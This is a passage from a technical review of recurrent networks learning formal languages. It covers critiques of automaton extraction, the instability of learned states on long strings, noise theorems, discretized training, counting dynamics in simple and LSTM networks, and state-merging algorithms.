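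Experimenters still have some freedom in choosing the threshold, especially in prediction experiments. The Reber network of Cleeremans and colleagues would have rejected almost every string if the threshold had been 0.6 instead of 0.3, because it usually divided its prediction between two legal letters.

The rotating point is also a weaker example than it first appears, because a finite automaton can recognise the sentences it produces at any one speed. There are at most three different sentences with two regions and at most seven with three regions. The higher classes appear only when the observer pools sentences from points that move more and more slowly, without limit.

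Jacobsson (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, reports Peter Tiňo's further objection that the point in Kolen's example moves in continuous time, so the observer divides time as well as space, whereas a recurrent network already runs in discrete steps. Jacobsson replies that dividing a continuous space can still distort the result, and considers Kolen's critique justified but not a reason to abandon extraction. Because extraction methods assume a finite automaton from the start, Jacobsson argues, researchers should ask how well the automaton approximates the network (its fidelity).

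Kolen accepted extraction as a way to design automata. An engineer who discards the network after extraction may not need to know how it worked. He compared training to the interior methods of linear programming, which reach a corner of the permitted region by moving through the middle instead of along the edges. The automata of Omlin and Giles, which were often more accurate than the networks they came from, are a good example. His objection is therefore much stronger against using extracted automata to explain networks than against using extraction to learn a grammar.

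### Clusters in untrained networks

Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, questioned the evidence that training creates clusters. He ran all Reber strings of up to eight letters through an untrained Elman-type network with two state units and random weights, then clustered the state vectors. They grouped clearly by the most recent letters. The states of a second-order network with random weights also formed hierarchical clusters of this kind.

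In the Reber grammar, groups of this kind match the nodes automatically, because the last two symbols of a grammatical string, counting the marker B, always determine the current node. For example, a string that ends in TX is at node 3, and one that ends in XX is at node 2. Kolen concluded that the "discovery" most often credited to training was independent of it, and that training seemed to adjust mainly how the output layer uses the state. He also suggested that in networks with small starting weights, much of the training time passes before the regions for different letters separate.

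Kolen's conclusion does not fully explain the three-unit network of Cleeremans and colleagues. Its cluster for node 5 mixed strings ending in V with strings ending in S, whereas an untrained network tends to separate strings by their last letter. Training had therefore probably changed the state vectors as well as the output layer. The clusters of the 15-unit network fit his account better, because they divided three of the nodes by the arc leading into them.

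### Why small weights group strings by recent symbols

Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, explained these early clusters mathematically. Let f_s(x) be the state vector that follows x when the network reads symbol s. The network is contractive if there is a number C below 1 such that, for every symbol and every pair of state vectors x and y,

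|f_s(x) − f_s(y)| ≤ C |x − y|

Each shared symbol multiplies the distance between two state vectors by at most C. With N logistic units, two state vectors are at most √N apart, so if two strings end in the same r symbols, their final vectors are at most C^r √N apart. Small weights make a network contractive because the slope of the logistic function is at most 1/4.

Tiňo and colleagues used 16 state units and starting weights within ±0.5. A rough calculation gives a C of about 0.6 for these values. Two strings with the same last ten symbols then lead to state vectors no more than 0.024 apart, even if one is a thousand symbols longer.

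They tested how well clusters of an untrained network's states can predict the next symbol. They ran a sequence through the network, divided its state vectors into at most 300 clusters and counted which symbols followed each cluster. The network still computed the state, but these counts replaced its output layer. They compared this method with a Markov model, which predicts the next symbol from the last few symbols, using more of them where this helps.

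One data set recorded changes in the activity of a chaotic laser, coded as four symbols. The other consisted of strings from a context-free language, such as 1243, in which 3s match earlier 1s and 4s match earlier 2s, in reverse order. In the table, a score of 0 means perfect prediction and 1 is the score for guessing equally among the four symbols.

| Model | Laser | Context-free language |
|---|---|---|
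| Markov model | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Clusters from untrained networks | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Clusters from trained networks | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Output of trained networks | 0.14 | 0.52 |

On the laser data, the untrained networks already predicted better than the Markov model, and training improved them little. On the context-free language, training closed about four fifths of the gap between the untrained networks' score of 0.68 and the best possible score of 0.477. Good predictions from a trained network's clusters are therefore weak evidence of learning when recent symbols carry most of the information.

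In *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*, Hammer and Tiňo (2003) proved that a definite memory machine, whose output depends only on the last L symbols for some fixed L, can approximate any contractive network as closely as desired on inputs of any length. They also proved that a contractive network can simulate any such machine. With 16 units and a contraction factor of C = 0.6, for example, the last 12 symbols determine the state vector to within 0.01.

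No definite memory machine can compute odd parity, because a 1 at the start of a string still affects the answer after any number of 0s. A contractive network, such as the hand-built parity network with H = 1, therefore cannot keep a fixed gap between its outputs for odd and even strings. To learn parity stably, a network has to leave the contractive range during training.

Contraction also helps with learning. Hammer and Tiňo proved that contractive networks with a fixed C, given enough random examples, will very likely have a low error on new ones, whatever the distribution of the data. Recurrent networks in general have no such guarantee.

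Contraction and chaos cause different problems for extraction. A contractive network keeps nearby vectors together, but clusters appear even without learning. Chaos separates nearby vectors, so a cluster may not correspond to a state. To recognise parity stably, a network must draw vectors together within each state's region while keeping the two regions apart.

### Controls for an extraction study

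Tiňo and colleagues recommend comparing a trained network with a Markov model and with a model extracted from the same network before training. To apply this to automata, an experimenter would run the same extraction procedure on the starting weights, with the same grid or number of clusters. Because the untrained network's output layer has learned nothing, each cell should take the most common label among the training strings that end there. The trained network's automaton is evidence of learned states only to the extent that it does better than the untrained network's automaton.

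The comparison is essential for the Reber grammar, where the last two symbols determine the node. It matters less for odd parity and Tomita's languages 5 and 6, where no fixed number of recent symbols determines the state. The bias towards recent symbols therefore cannot explain how Giles and colleagues extracted the correct four-state automaton for language 5 from their network's clusters.

Kolen's argument about diverging vectors requires a separate test. The experimenter can take many vectors from each cell instead of one, run the network from each vector on the same continuations, and count how often the outputs differ. The continuations need to be long, since the 1,000 points in Kolen's example gave identical outputs for six steps before they first differed.

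## How stable the learned automata were

Omlin and Giles's networks made errors more than five times as often on strings of 1,000 symbols as on short ones. Many other networks of the period did well on strings like those they were trained on but failed on longer ones. Each state of the automaton has its own region in the network's state space. According to Forcada, networks usually fail on longer strings because the regions they visit grow as strings get longer, until the regions merge. The state vector then no longer shows which state the automaton would be in.

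### How states merge on long strings

Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1993), in *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks*, observed this in second-order networks with four or five state units. They trained the networks on Tomita's languages 1, 4, 5 and 7, and on a vending machine that accepts any sequence of coins worth more than 30 cents. The training sets contained 100 to 300 random strings, with a maximum length of 10 to 20 symbols.

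One network learned language 4 from 100 strings of up to 15 symbols. On these strings, its state vectors formed well-separated clusters. On strings of up to 50 symbols, the vectors after the fifteenth symbol drifted into the space between the clusters, and eventually the clusters became indistinguishable. Zeng and colleagues saw the same behaviour in 14 of 15 trained networks, not counting those for the vending machine, which accepts all long strings. They still extracted correct automata, because they took the state vectors from the short training strings.

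Even a network with a single state unit can fail this way. Suppose a network must accept every string that contains a 1. The automaton has two states, "no 1 yet" and "1 seen", and reading a 0 never changes the state. The unit's activation x starts at 0 and becomes 1 when the network reads a 1. Each 0 changes x to g(5x + b), where g is the logistic function and b is a bias. The network accepts the string if x is above 0.5 at the end. The table shows x for two values of b as the network reads 0s after a 1.

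| Number of 0s after the 1 | x with b = −2.6 | x with b = −2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 24 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 25 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 40 | 0.81 | 0.10 |

With b = −2.7, the activations that represent "1 seen" stay between 0.74 and 1 as long as no more than ten zeros follow the 1. With up to 24 zeros, they fall as low as 0.53. The 25th zero takes x below the threshold, and after 40 zeros the two states have merged, because x is 0.10, the value it also approaches if the string never contained a 1. With b = −2.6, x settles at 0.81.

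The difference is that only the network with b = −2.6 has a fixed point above 0.5. At a fixed point, x = g(5x + b), so

b = ln(x/(1 − x)) − 5x

For x above 0.5, the right-hand side has a minimum of −2.6556, at x = 0.72. If b is below this minimum by a small amount δ, the high fixed point no longer exists, but x still changes very slowly near 0.72 and takes roughly 6.6/√δ symbols to pass through that region. With b = −2.656, the network would retain the 1 for more than 300 symbols and then lose it.

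The networks with −2.6 and −2.7 both classify all strings of 15 symbols correctly, so training on these strings by gradient descent does little to favor −2.6 over −2.7. Testing on longer strings can reveal a failure, but a network that passes may still fail on even longer ones.

### What a stable network must look like

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that a network performing a finite-state computation despite noise must organise its state space to match the states of the minimal automaton. Tiňo, Horne and colleagues explain in a 1995 technical report, *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, that the theorem requires the network to classify every string correctly even if every update of the state vector is wrong by up to some fixed amount ε. The accepting and rejecting regions must also be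 closed, meaning they include their boundaries. Casey justified assuming noise by pointing out that every digital computer makes rounding errors.

Each state of the automaton needs its own region of the network's state space. According to *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* (2002), these regions must be closed and have some interior, so none can be just a point or line. A region can include every state vector from which the network produces the same outputs as the automaton would from the corresponding state.

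The regions for two different states of a minimal automaton cannot overlap. Some continuation is accepted from one state and rejected from the other, so a state vector in both regions would have to lead to both acceptance and rejection of that continuation.

Loops in the automaton imply attractors in the network. Suppose the automaton stays in state q when it reads the symbol a. Then reading a must map every vector in q's region to a vector in the same region. Because the network tolerates errors of size ε, the new vector must also lie some distance from the region's edge, so the region maps into a smaller set inside it. Reading a again maps that set into a still smaller one, and so on. The intersection of these nested sets is an attractor.

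In the one-unit example, reading a 0 leaves the automaton in whichever of its two states it was in, so a stable network needs two attractors. With b = −2.6 the network has two, at 0.12 and 0.81, and it can tolerate errors of up to about 0.01 at every symbol. With b = −2.7 it has only one, so it cannot recognise the language robustly, even if it does well on short strings.

Casey's result also explains when extraction with a regular grid will succeed. Closed regions that do not overlap have a smallest distance d between them. With N state units and q intervals per unit, the diagonal of a cell is √N/q. If q is larger than √N/d, no cell can touch two regions, so all the reachable vectors in a cell belong to the same state. For four units and a gap of 0.2, q = 11 is enough, although this already gives 14,641 cells. In practice, however, the experimenter does not know d.

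In a corollary of the 1996 article, Casey extended the result to all algorithmic computation and concluded that networks with a fixed number of noisy state units can do no more than finite automata. His proof was flawed because it relied on a more general version of the main theorem than the article stated. In *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998), he states the general version and uses it to prove the corollary correctly.

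The theorem does not show whether a particular trained network meets its conditions, and Blair and Pollack's test suggested that some do not. Forcada adds that most extraction methods assume a network behaves as an automaton but cannot test whether it does.

### How the kind of noise matters

In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen (1998) proved that even an arbitrarily small amount of noise reduces the power of a broad class of analog machines to that of finite automata. The class includes noisy neural networks and networks of spiking neurons. With such noise, Pollack's machine for balanced parentheses, for example, would fail beyond some depth of nesting.

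This is an upper limit, and some kinds of noise lower it further. Maass and Sontag prove in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions* that networks cannot recognise many regular languages if noise can move the state vector anywhere in a large part of the state space. Gaussian noise can do this because it allows very large errors, although they are rare.

Parity shows the problem. Suppose noise moves the state vector into the wrong region with probability p at every symbol. Two such errors cancel, so after n symbols the network is correct with probability

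½ (1 + (1 − 2p)^n)

With p = 0.001, the network's accuracy is 91% after 100 symbols but only 57% after 1,000. A smaller p slows the decline, but accuracy always approaches chance on long enough strings. Casey assumed that noise has a strict limit, in which case such jumps cannot happen if the network's regions are far enough apart. Rounding errors in a computer also have a limit, so Casey's assumption is more relevant to the networks of this period.

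### Loops without fixed points

Tiňo, Horne and colleagues examined how training creates the attractors that stability requires. They treated each symbol as a separate transformation of the state space and studied what happens when the network reads that symbol repeatedly. In their experiments, a stable loop was always an attractive fixed point. When a repeated symbol moved the automaton through a cycle of several states, the network's state vector usually settled into a cycle of the same length.

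They also proved that if the state vectors for a looping state gather close to a corner of the state space, where every activation is 0 or 1, multiplying all the weights by a large enough factor guarantees an attractive fixed point near that corner. Omlin and Giles's encoding uses large weights for a similar purpose.

One experiment shows how a network can work without the fixed points it should have. The network had to learn a machine with four states, A, B, C and D, that gives an output after every symbol. The symbol b moves the machine from A to B, from B to C and from C to D, where it stays. The symbol a leaves the state unchanged, and the machine then outputs 1, 2, 3 or 4 depending on the state. The training strings contained at most five a's in a row.

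A network with two state units learned to reproduce the training set perfectly. But its transformation for the symbol a had only two attractive fixed points, one for A and one for D. The state vectors for B and C lay close to, and on opposite sides of, the boundary between the areas that these two points attract. From there, repeated a's first moved the state vector along the boundary, and only later towards one of the fixed points. The unit in the earlier example passed slowly through the area around 0.72 in much the same way.

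The network gave the correct output for up to eight a's after one b, and up to ten a's after two b's. With more a's, the vector for B moved towards the fixed point for D, and the vector for C moved towards the fixed point for A. Tiňo and colleagues note that extraction could still yield the correct four-state machine from this network if it used only short strings and a grid that separated the four regions.

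At the start of training, the transformation for the input a had a single fixed point because the weights were small. A bifurcation at epoch 59 produced two attractive fixed points. A third existed from epoch 138 to epoch 321, when further training destroyed it. The training strings were too short for its disappearance to cause errors, since the network could handle five a's without it.

A network with three state units learned the same machine with all four fixed points and generalised correctly. The extra unit may have allowed all four to form, but the starting weights could also explain the difference, because Tiňo and colleagues describe only one network of each size in detail.

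They found a similar mixture of stable and unstable loops in a larger machine, with seven states, from a collection of circuit benchmarks. They trained a network with six state units on 3,500 strings of 3 to 35 symbols. The symbol a is a loop in all seven states, but the network had suitable fixed points for only three of them. After more than five a's, state 3 began to behave like state 2, and after more than eight, state 5 behaved like state 1. States 1 and 2 lasted for 27 and 40 a's, and then the network approached a fixed point that did not correspond to any state of the machine.

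This suggests a better test than random long strings, which rarely contain long runs of the same symbol. For each state with a loop, the experimenter can start from its state vector, repeat the looping symbol until the vector settles, and check whether different states still give different answers. Longer paths that return to the same state, such as alternating 0s and 1s, need separate tests in which the whole path is repeated in the same way.

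### Forcing the states to be discrete

Zeng and colleagues proposed a more drastic remedy, making the network's continuous states discrete like an automaton's. After every symbol, each state unit computes an ordinary logistic activation, which the network replaces with 0.8 if it is at least 0.5 and with 0.2 otherwise. Small errors therefore disappear at every step. With four state units, the network has at most 16 possible state vectors.

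Rounding the activations of a trained network does not work. In one test, it reduced accuracy on the training set from 100% to 85%. The experimenter does not know in advance where training will put the clusters of activations, and so has no good values to round to. The network therefore has to use discrete states during training as well. But the slope of a step function is zero everywhere except at the step, where it is undefined, so gradient descent cannot use it to adjust the weights.

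To get round this, Zeng and colleagues computed the states with the step function and the weight changes with the slope of the smooth logistic function. They called the result a pseudo-gradient. It indicates roughly how close a unit is to switching and in which direction, but following it does not guarantee that the error will fall.

In their experiments, the method worked nearly as well as ordinary training. It took 30% more epochs on average, although this figure depends on the stopping rules, which differed. The ordinary networks could stop once every error was below 0.2, whereas the discrete ones had to classify every training string correctly. For language 4, a discrete network with four units learned the training set in 27 epochs and used six state vectors. These were the states of an automaton, and minimisation reduced them to Tomita's four.

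Extraction from such a network needs no grid or clustering. The extracted automaton matches the network's behavior exactly, because the network is itself a finite automaton.

Zeng and colleagues rightly wrote that a network that has learned the correct machine will classify strings of any length correctly. But a discrete network can also learn the wrong machine, and it will then make the same errors consistently. The method removes drift, but the choice among automata that fit the training strings still depends on the data.

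Units with two values can represent far less than units with a continuous range. Zeng and colleagues answered this objection by arguing that ordinary networks distinguish states well at first but lose that ability completely on long strings. For a regular language, the extra capacity is therefore of little use unless the network can preserve it.

Das and Mozer (1994), in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, criticised the pseudo-gradient approach because rounding makes the error surface flat in some places and discontinuous in others. Their system, DOLCE, introduces discrete states gradually. It assumes that every state vector h is a noisy copy of one of T true states c_1, …, c_T. The probability that h came from state i is

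p(i | h) ∝ q_i σ_i^(−N) exp(−|h − c_i|² / 2σ_i²)

Here q_i is how common state i is, σ_i is the spread of the noise around it, and N is the number of state units. The network replaces h with the average of the true states, weighted by these probabilities, before it reads the next symbol.

The effect depends on the spread. Suppose a unit has two equally common true states, 0.2 and 0.8, and its activation is 0.6. If the spread σ is 0.3, the replacement is also about 0.60, so the network behaves almost as if there were no clusters. If σ is 0.1, the replacement is 0.80. DOLCE reduces the spread as the training error falls, so the states are soft at first, when gradient descent needs a smooth error surface, and become discrete as training succeeds.

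Gradient descent adjusts the positions, spreads and frequencies of the true states along with the network's weights. Das and Mozer start with more states than they expect to need and add a penalty that favours using fewer.

They compared five methods on the seven Tomita languages. The training sets had 50 to 150 strings of at most 5 to 10 symbols, half of them valid:

- an ordinary recurrent network with no clustering;
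- an ordinary network whose states they clustered after training;
- a network with rigid rounding during training, similar to that of Zeng and colleagues;
- a version of DOLCE whose clustering ignored the classification error;
- the full version described above.

They trained ten networks per method and language, and tested each on 3,000 new strings, again half valid. Both versions of DOLCE made fewer errors than the other three methods, and the full version was consistently the best.

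Because the test set was balanced, a network could not score well simply by rejecting most strings. But Das and Mozer do not give the lengths of the test strings, so the results show better generalisation but not how much of it came from stability on long strings. They also replaced runs that failed to learn the training set, which hides any difference in how often the methods failed.

### Longer training and training with noise

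Some ordinary networks became stable without any rounding or clustering. In *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, Manolios and Fanelli (1994) trained first-order networks with the full gradient on short strings and tested them on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. The networks were often correct on every test string. Manolios and Fanelli concluded that a network trained long enough can become a true finite automaton because of the attractors in its state space.

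Longer training can help because the targets are usually 0 and 1, which a logistic unit can approach but never reach. Some error therefore always remains, and gradient descent can keep enlarging the weights. In the one-unit example, raising the weight from 5 to 6 while leaving b at −2.7 restores the high fixed point, now at 0.95, so the network retains the 1 indefinitely.

Manolios and Fanelli also found that a measure based on the clusters correlated with stability. According to Forcada, they proposed the size of the clusters as an indicator of how well a network will generalise. An experimenter could then look for signs of instability before the network makes any errors, since clusters that keep spreading are likely to merge eventually.

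Longer training did not make three of Blair and Pollack's networks regular, perhaps because Tomita's training sets were so small. The four-state machine shows that continued training can remove a fixed point as well as create one.

Adding noise during training pushes a network more directly to form stable states. If noise changes a logistic unit's total input by 0.5, the activation changes by about 0.12 when the input was 0, where the function is steepest. When the input was 4, the activation changes by only about 0.01. A network can therefore reduce the errors that noise causes by moving its units towards 0 or 1, where the function is flat. This flatness also draws nearby state vectors together, as an attractor must.

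In *Separation of Memory and Processing in Dual Recurrent Neural Networks*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) added noise to the activation function of the recurrent units, which forced the units into nearly binary values and made the networks behave much like finite automata. Their design also has a feedforward layer that receives both the recurrent layer's output and the current input, so the recurrent units can serve mainly as memory. The resulting models were simpler, easier to interpret and more accurate than Elman networks and LSTMs on several problems, including regular languages and addition in different bases.

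Training with noise has a similar effect to the rounding used by Zeng and colleagues, but keeps the network smooth enough for ordinary gradient descent. Unlike rounding, it does not guarantee stability, because a network can reduce its average error under noise and still have a few transitions that fail on long strings.

### Tests on much longer strings

Recent experiments show that networks can avoid drift, but some still drift. The networks that Wang and colleagues trained on languages 3 and 4 in 2017 made more errors on longer strings, even though they had far more training data than Tomita's sets provided.

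The best evidence that ordinary training can produce very stable states comes from van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks. The successful ones were still correct on strings of length 10,000. By the formula above, an error rate of one in 100,000 symbols would cause wrong answers on about 9% of strings of that length.

This success depended on having enough training data and small starting weights. Researchers still test whether each new design generalises to longer strings, as in the 2026 work on log-depth recurrent units, which used the Tomita languages. A network's accuracy at the lengths it was trained on is still a poor predictor of whether it has learned a stable automaton.

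## Networks that learned to count

In the experiments on regular languages, a stable network had to distinguish a fixed number of states. Other experimenters trained networks on languages that no finite automaton recognises, to see what the networks would learn instead. The simplest such language is a^n b^n, a run of a's followed by the same number of b's.

As with balanced parentheses, an automaton would need a different state after each number of a's, so no finite number of states is enough. A finite automaton can still handle all strings up to a chosen depth N with 2N + 2 states: N + 1 to count the a's, N to count down the b's, and a trap state. For depths 0 to 10, that is 22 states. Such an automaton rejects every deeper string. Wiles, Blair and Bodén therefore argue in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that a network that handles depths beyond its training data cannot simply have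 built a state for each training case.

### The first experiments

Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, trained 20 networks with only two hidden units to predict the next symbol in a stream of strings of the form aⁿbⁿ. A network cannot predict when the a's will end, but after the first b it can predict every symbol through the a that begins the next string. The training set had 356 strings with n from 1 to 11, of which 129 were ab and only seven had n = 11. The test strings covered every n from 1 to 30.

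| Symbols read in training | Results |
|---|---|
| 1 million | nine networks correct for n = 7, one for n = 11 |
| 2 million | four networks correct up to n = 12, one up to n = 18 |
| 3 million | no network correct beyond n = 11 |

Most of the other networks learned to predict that the next symbol would match the one they had just read. Among the predictable symbols, this rule fails only at the last b, so for n = 10 it gets nine out of ten right. Further groups of 20 networks gave much the same results, and at least one network in each group reached about n = 18. Wiles and Elman give 18 as the best result in their abstract and 21 in their discussion. They extended their best network's range to n = 85 by adjusting its recurrent weights by hand.

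### Contracting and expanding at matching rates

Both hidden units in Wiles and Elman's network oscillated, although they had expected to find one whose activation rose with each a and fell with each b. Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999), in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*, analysed the solution as a dynamical system in which one symbol contracts the state towards a fixed point and the other expands it away from a different one.

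Rodriguez and Wiles, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*, describe a counter that uses a single number z. It starts at 0 and takes the values 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.75, 0.5 and 0 as the machine reads aaabbb. These values follow if each a changes z to z/2 + 1/2 and each b changes it to 2z − 1. (The printed formula for b subtracts only 0.5, which would not bring z back to 0.) Each a halves the distance between z and 1, and each b doubles it, much as in the balanced-parentheses machine. After n a's the distance is 2^(−n), and n b's restore it to 1.

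A trained network uses two fixed points. In a network that Wiles and colleagues analysed, a's draw the state vector towards the point (0.44, 0.03), and each a multiplies the remaining distance by about −0.775. The first b moves the state close to (0.05, 0.41), a fixed point that repels it while the network reads b's. Each further b multiplies the distance by about −1.36. Both multipliers are negative, so the state oscillates from one side of the fixed point to the other. Since 0.775 × 1.36 is about 1.05, the b's expand the distance at nearly the same rate as the a's shrank it. The last b carries the state across the line where the network's prediction changes from b to a.

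The first b must also preserve the distance that the a's have left. *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995), an early report on this analysis, gives a condition for this. The repelling point attracts the state along one line and repels it along another, and the fixed point for a must lie on the line of attraction. The first b then puts the state near the repelling point, at a distance that depends on the number of a's.

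### How a small mismatch limits the count

If the two rates are not exactly reciprocal, the error grows with every pair of symbols. Suppose the distance starts at 1, each a halves it, each b multiplies it by f, and the network predicts a new string once the distance exceeds 0.75. After n a's and n b's, the distance is (f/2)^n instead of 1.

| Factor f for b | Largest n counted correctly |
|---|---|
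| 2 | no limit |
| 1.998 | 287 |
| 1.98 | 28 |
| 1.8 | 2 |

With a mismatch of 1%, the network can thus count to 28, and with a mismatch of 0.1%, it can count about ten times as high. If f is slightly too large, the network predicts the end too early instead of too late. With f = 2.02, this first happens at n = 42.

The 1995 report gives the measured rates for four networks with two hidden units. The first three columns of the next table come from it. For a perfect match, the product would be 1.

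| Largest n | Factor for a | Factor for b | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.637 | −1.536 | 0.98 |
| 16 | −0.710 | −1.455 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 0.408 | 0.832 | 0.34 |
| 7 | 0.242 | 1.29 | 0.31 |

The two networks that counted furthest had nearly reciprocal rates, and both oscillated. Alternating between sides of the fixed point makes the end of the string easier to detect. In the example with a factor of 2, the network must distinguish the final distance of 1 from the previous distance of 0.5. With a factor of −2, the previous state is on the other side of the fixed point and the nearest earlier state on the same side is at 0.25, so the distance can drift further before the network makes an error.

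For networks with no repelling point, the rates explain why the count soon fails but not exactly where. One such network reached n = 8, although its rates had a product of 0.34, for which the simple calculation predicts failure almost immediately. The rates hold only near a fixed point, and in place of the missing repelling point the report used the place where the network's activations changed least.

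Numerical precision is a second limit, as in the balanced-parentheses machine. With a factor of one half, ordinary 16-digit arithmetic loses the count after 54 a's. Noise causes errors much earlier, because each b enlarges any error in the state along with the distance. A stable network for a regular language shrinks such errors within each state's region, but a counting network that did this while reading b's would also erase the count.

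### Why training lost the solution

To count far, a network needs rates close to 1 in absolute value, so that the distance to the fixed point does not shrink too quickly. Wiles and colleagues show that this puts the weights close to a bifurcation. A fixed point attracts if its rate is between −1 and 1 and repels if its rate is below −1. One hidden unit must therefore have a rate just above −1 and the other a rate just below it.

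Near the boundary, a small change in the weights can turn an attracting point into a repelling one, and the error gradient becomes large and erratic. In a typical run, the weights moved smoothly towards a solution, began to fluctuate, and then jumped away from it. This probably explains why Wiles and Elman's networks lost their ability to generalise somewhere between two and three million symbols into training.

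Results from a different training method support this explanation. Bradley Tonkes, Alan Blair and Janet Wiles adjusted the weights by hill-climbing, the method Tomita had used on automata. The network learned the task stably with this method, and one network counted to n = 49. Its range jumped from 42 to 49 in a single step. The design can therefore count much further than it usually did when trained by gradient descent.

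### Languages that need more than one count

The language a^n b^n c^n is context-sensitive, and a single stack is not enough to recognise it. A network can handle it by counting along two directions of its state space at once. While the network reads b's, its state expands along one direction to count down the a's, and contracts along another to count the b's. It then counts down from this second total as it reads the c's.

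Mikael Bodén and Janet Wiles trained second-order networks of Pollack's type on this language, with two or three hidden units. For a network with two hidden units, Wiles and colleagues report rates of −0.725 and −1.42 for a and b, and −0.762 and −1.34 for b and c. The product of each pair is close to 1.03. The network only had to use the same mechanism twice, although in automata theory a context-sensitive language requires a different kind of machine from a context-free one.

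The networks generalised poorly, however. *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters* (Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2002) reports that, with training strings up to n = 10, the best networks reached n = 12 in 8% of trials. Simple recurrent networks seemed unable to learn the task by backpropagation through time, although Chalup and Blair trained one with three hidden units by hill-climbing.

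Rodriguez and Wiles trained networks on a language that requires storing one count while using another. Its strings consist of n a's, m b's, m B's and n A's, in that order. The networks had five hidden units, and the training set had 68 strings with at most 12 symbols in each half. No network learned the whole training set, and the best made one error on each of 28 strings. But it also handled a 36-symbol string with nine of each letter, and its training strings with nine a's had contained at most three b's. After the last B, the network's state vectors formed clusters according to the number of a's, so it had kept the earlier count.

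*Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* (Rodriguez, 2001) extended this work to various tasks that involve copying and storing counts. Schmidhuber, Gers and Eck (2002) pointed out that these networks did not generalise well to much longer strings and often failed to learn the training set.

### Counting with LSTM

LSTM networks generalised much further. In *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages* (2001), Gers and Schmidhuber described them as the first recurrent networks to learn a context-sensitive language. This description is fair only if learning means generalising well, because Chalup and Blair's network and Bodén and Wiles's networks had already learned training sets for the same language.

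The next table compares results on a^n b^n c^n for networks with about 70 weights each, trained on n from 1 to 10. A Kalman filter uses information from all the training so far to compute each weight change, whereas gradient descent uses only the current gradient.

| Network and training method | Successful runs | Average largest n | Best n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional network, gradient descent | 8% | 12 | 18 |
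| LSTM, gradient descent | 90% | 28 | 52 |
| LSTM, Kalman filter | 100% | 434 | 2,743 |

Gers and colleagues trained LSTM networks by gradient descent on strings with n up to 40, and the networks were correct up to n = 500, the longest strings tested (1,500 symbols). Short training examples mattered, because networks that saw only n = 20 and n = 21 rarely succeeded, and those that did were correct on average only from n = 17 to n = 23.

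Cybertronai's *anbn-anbncn*, a small reimplementation that uses a different version of gradient descent, gives similar results. After training on n up to 10, five networks reached between n = 18 and n = 29 on a^n b^n c^n. On a^n b^n, five others reached at least n = 65, and three of them passed every test up to the limit of n = 100.

An LSTM memory cell can count by addition because its feedback weight is fixed at 1. In the networks that Gers and colleagues analysed, one cell typically rose by a fixed amount with each a and fell by slightly more with each b, while a second cell did the same for b's and c's. A mismatch between the two amounts limits how far the cell can count. If each b subtracts 0.1% more than each a adds, the cell reaches zero one symbol early once the string has about 1,000 a's.

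An LSTM cell has the advantage of keeping neighbouring counts a full step apart, however high the count goes. In a contracting network, the gap between them shrinks exponentially, because all the counts must fit into a bounded space. Because the LSTM cell's weight is fixed, training also does not have to hold a unit close to a bifurcation.

### What extraction recovers from a counter

For example, an experimenter might extract an automaton from the counter with a factor of one half, using q = 8. The values of z after zero, one, two and three a's fall into different intervals, but all higher counts share the last interval with three. The partition algorithm therefore records that a fourth a changes nothing. The extracted automaton counts correctly up to three, but it treats 20 a's followed by three b's as a complete string.

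Doubling the number of intervals adds only one to the highest count. With q = 1,024 intervals, the automaton counts to 10, and counting to 49 would take more than 10^14. Each automaton is a truncated version of the counter, and its size depends on the grid the experimenter chose.

Omlin and Giles's rule for choosing an automaton would hide this growth. Suppose the training set contains the valid strings up to n = 11 and similar strings with one b missing, labelled invalid. The rule stops at q = 1,025, the first grid that separates ten a's from eleven, and the chosen automaton fails from n = 12 onwards, although the counter it came from still works. In the experiments on regular languages, the extracted automaton was often more accurate than the network, but here it loses the network's ability to generalise.

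Analyzing a network's fixed points and its rates of contraction and expansion gives a general rule for how it counts, which a finite automaton does not. Wiles and colleagues calculate that an automaton would need 100 states to describe the network that counted to 49, whereas four directions of contraction and expansion, with matching rates, describe how it counts at any depth. The rates also explain why the count eventually fails. Wiles and Elman extended one network's range to 85 through manual adjustments, which fits this account because small changes to the recurrent weights alter the rates.

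Any network running on a digital computer has finitely many states, so a large enough finite automaton could reproduce its behaviour. Wiles and colleagues accept this but argue that the shorter description better predicts how the network generalises. Their argument is persuasive for networks with two or three hidden units, whose state vectors a researcher can plot. Wiles and Elman expected larger networks to be a major challenge, because interactions among many units allow much more complex dynamics.

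## Recurrent networks against state-merging algorithms

For regular languages, a state-merging algorithm can build an automaton directly from labelled strings, without a network to train and extract it from. Like Tomita's hill climber, it works on the automaton itself, but it starts from a tree of the training strings and simplifies it by merging states step by step. By 1997 such algorithms were learning automata with about 500 states, while most trained networks had learned automata with ten states or fewer.

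### How state merging works

Suppose a sample for odd parity has two accepted strings, 1 and 01, and two rejected strings, 11 and 101. The algorithm first builds a prefix tree, which has one state for each beginning of a training string: the start state, 0, 1, 01, 10, 11 and 101. It marks 1 and 01 as accepting and 11 and 101 as rejecting, and leaves the other three unlabelled.

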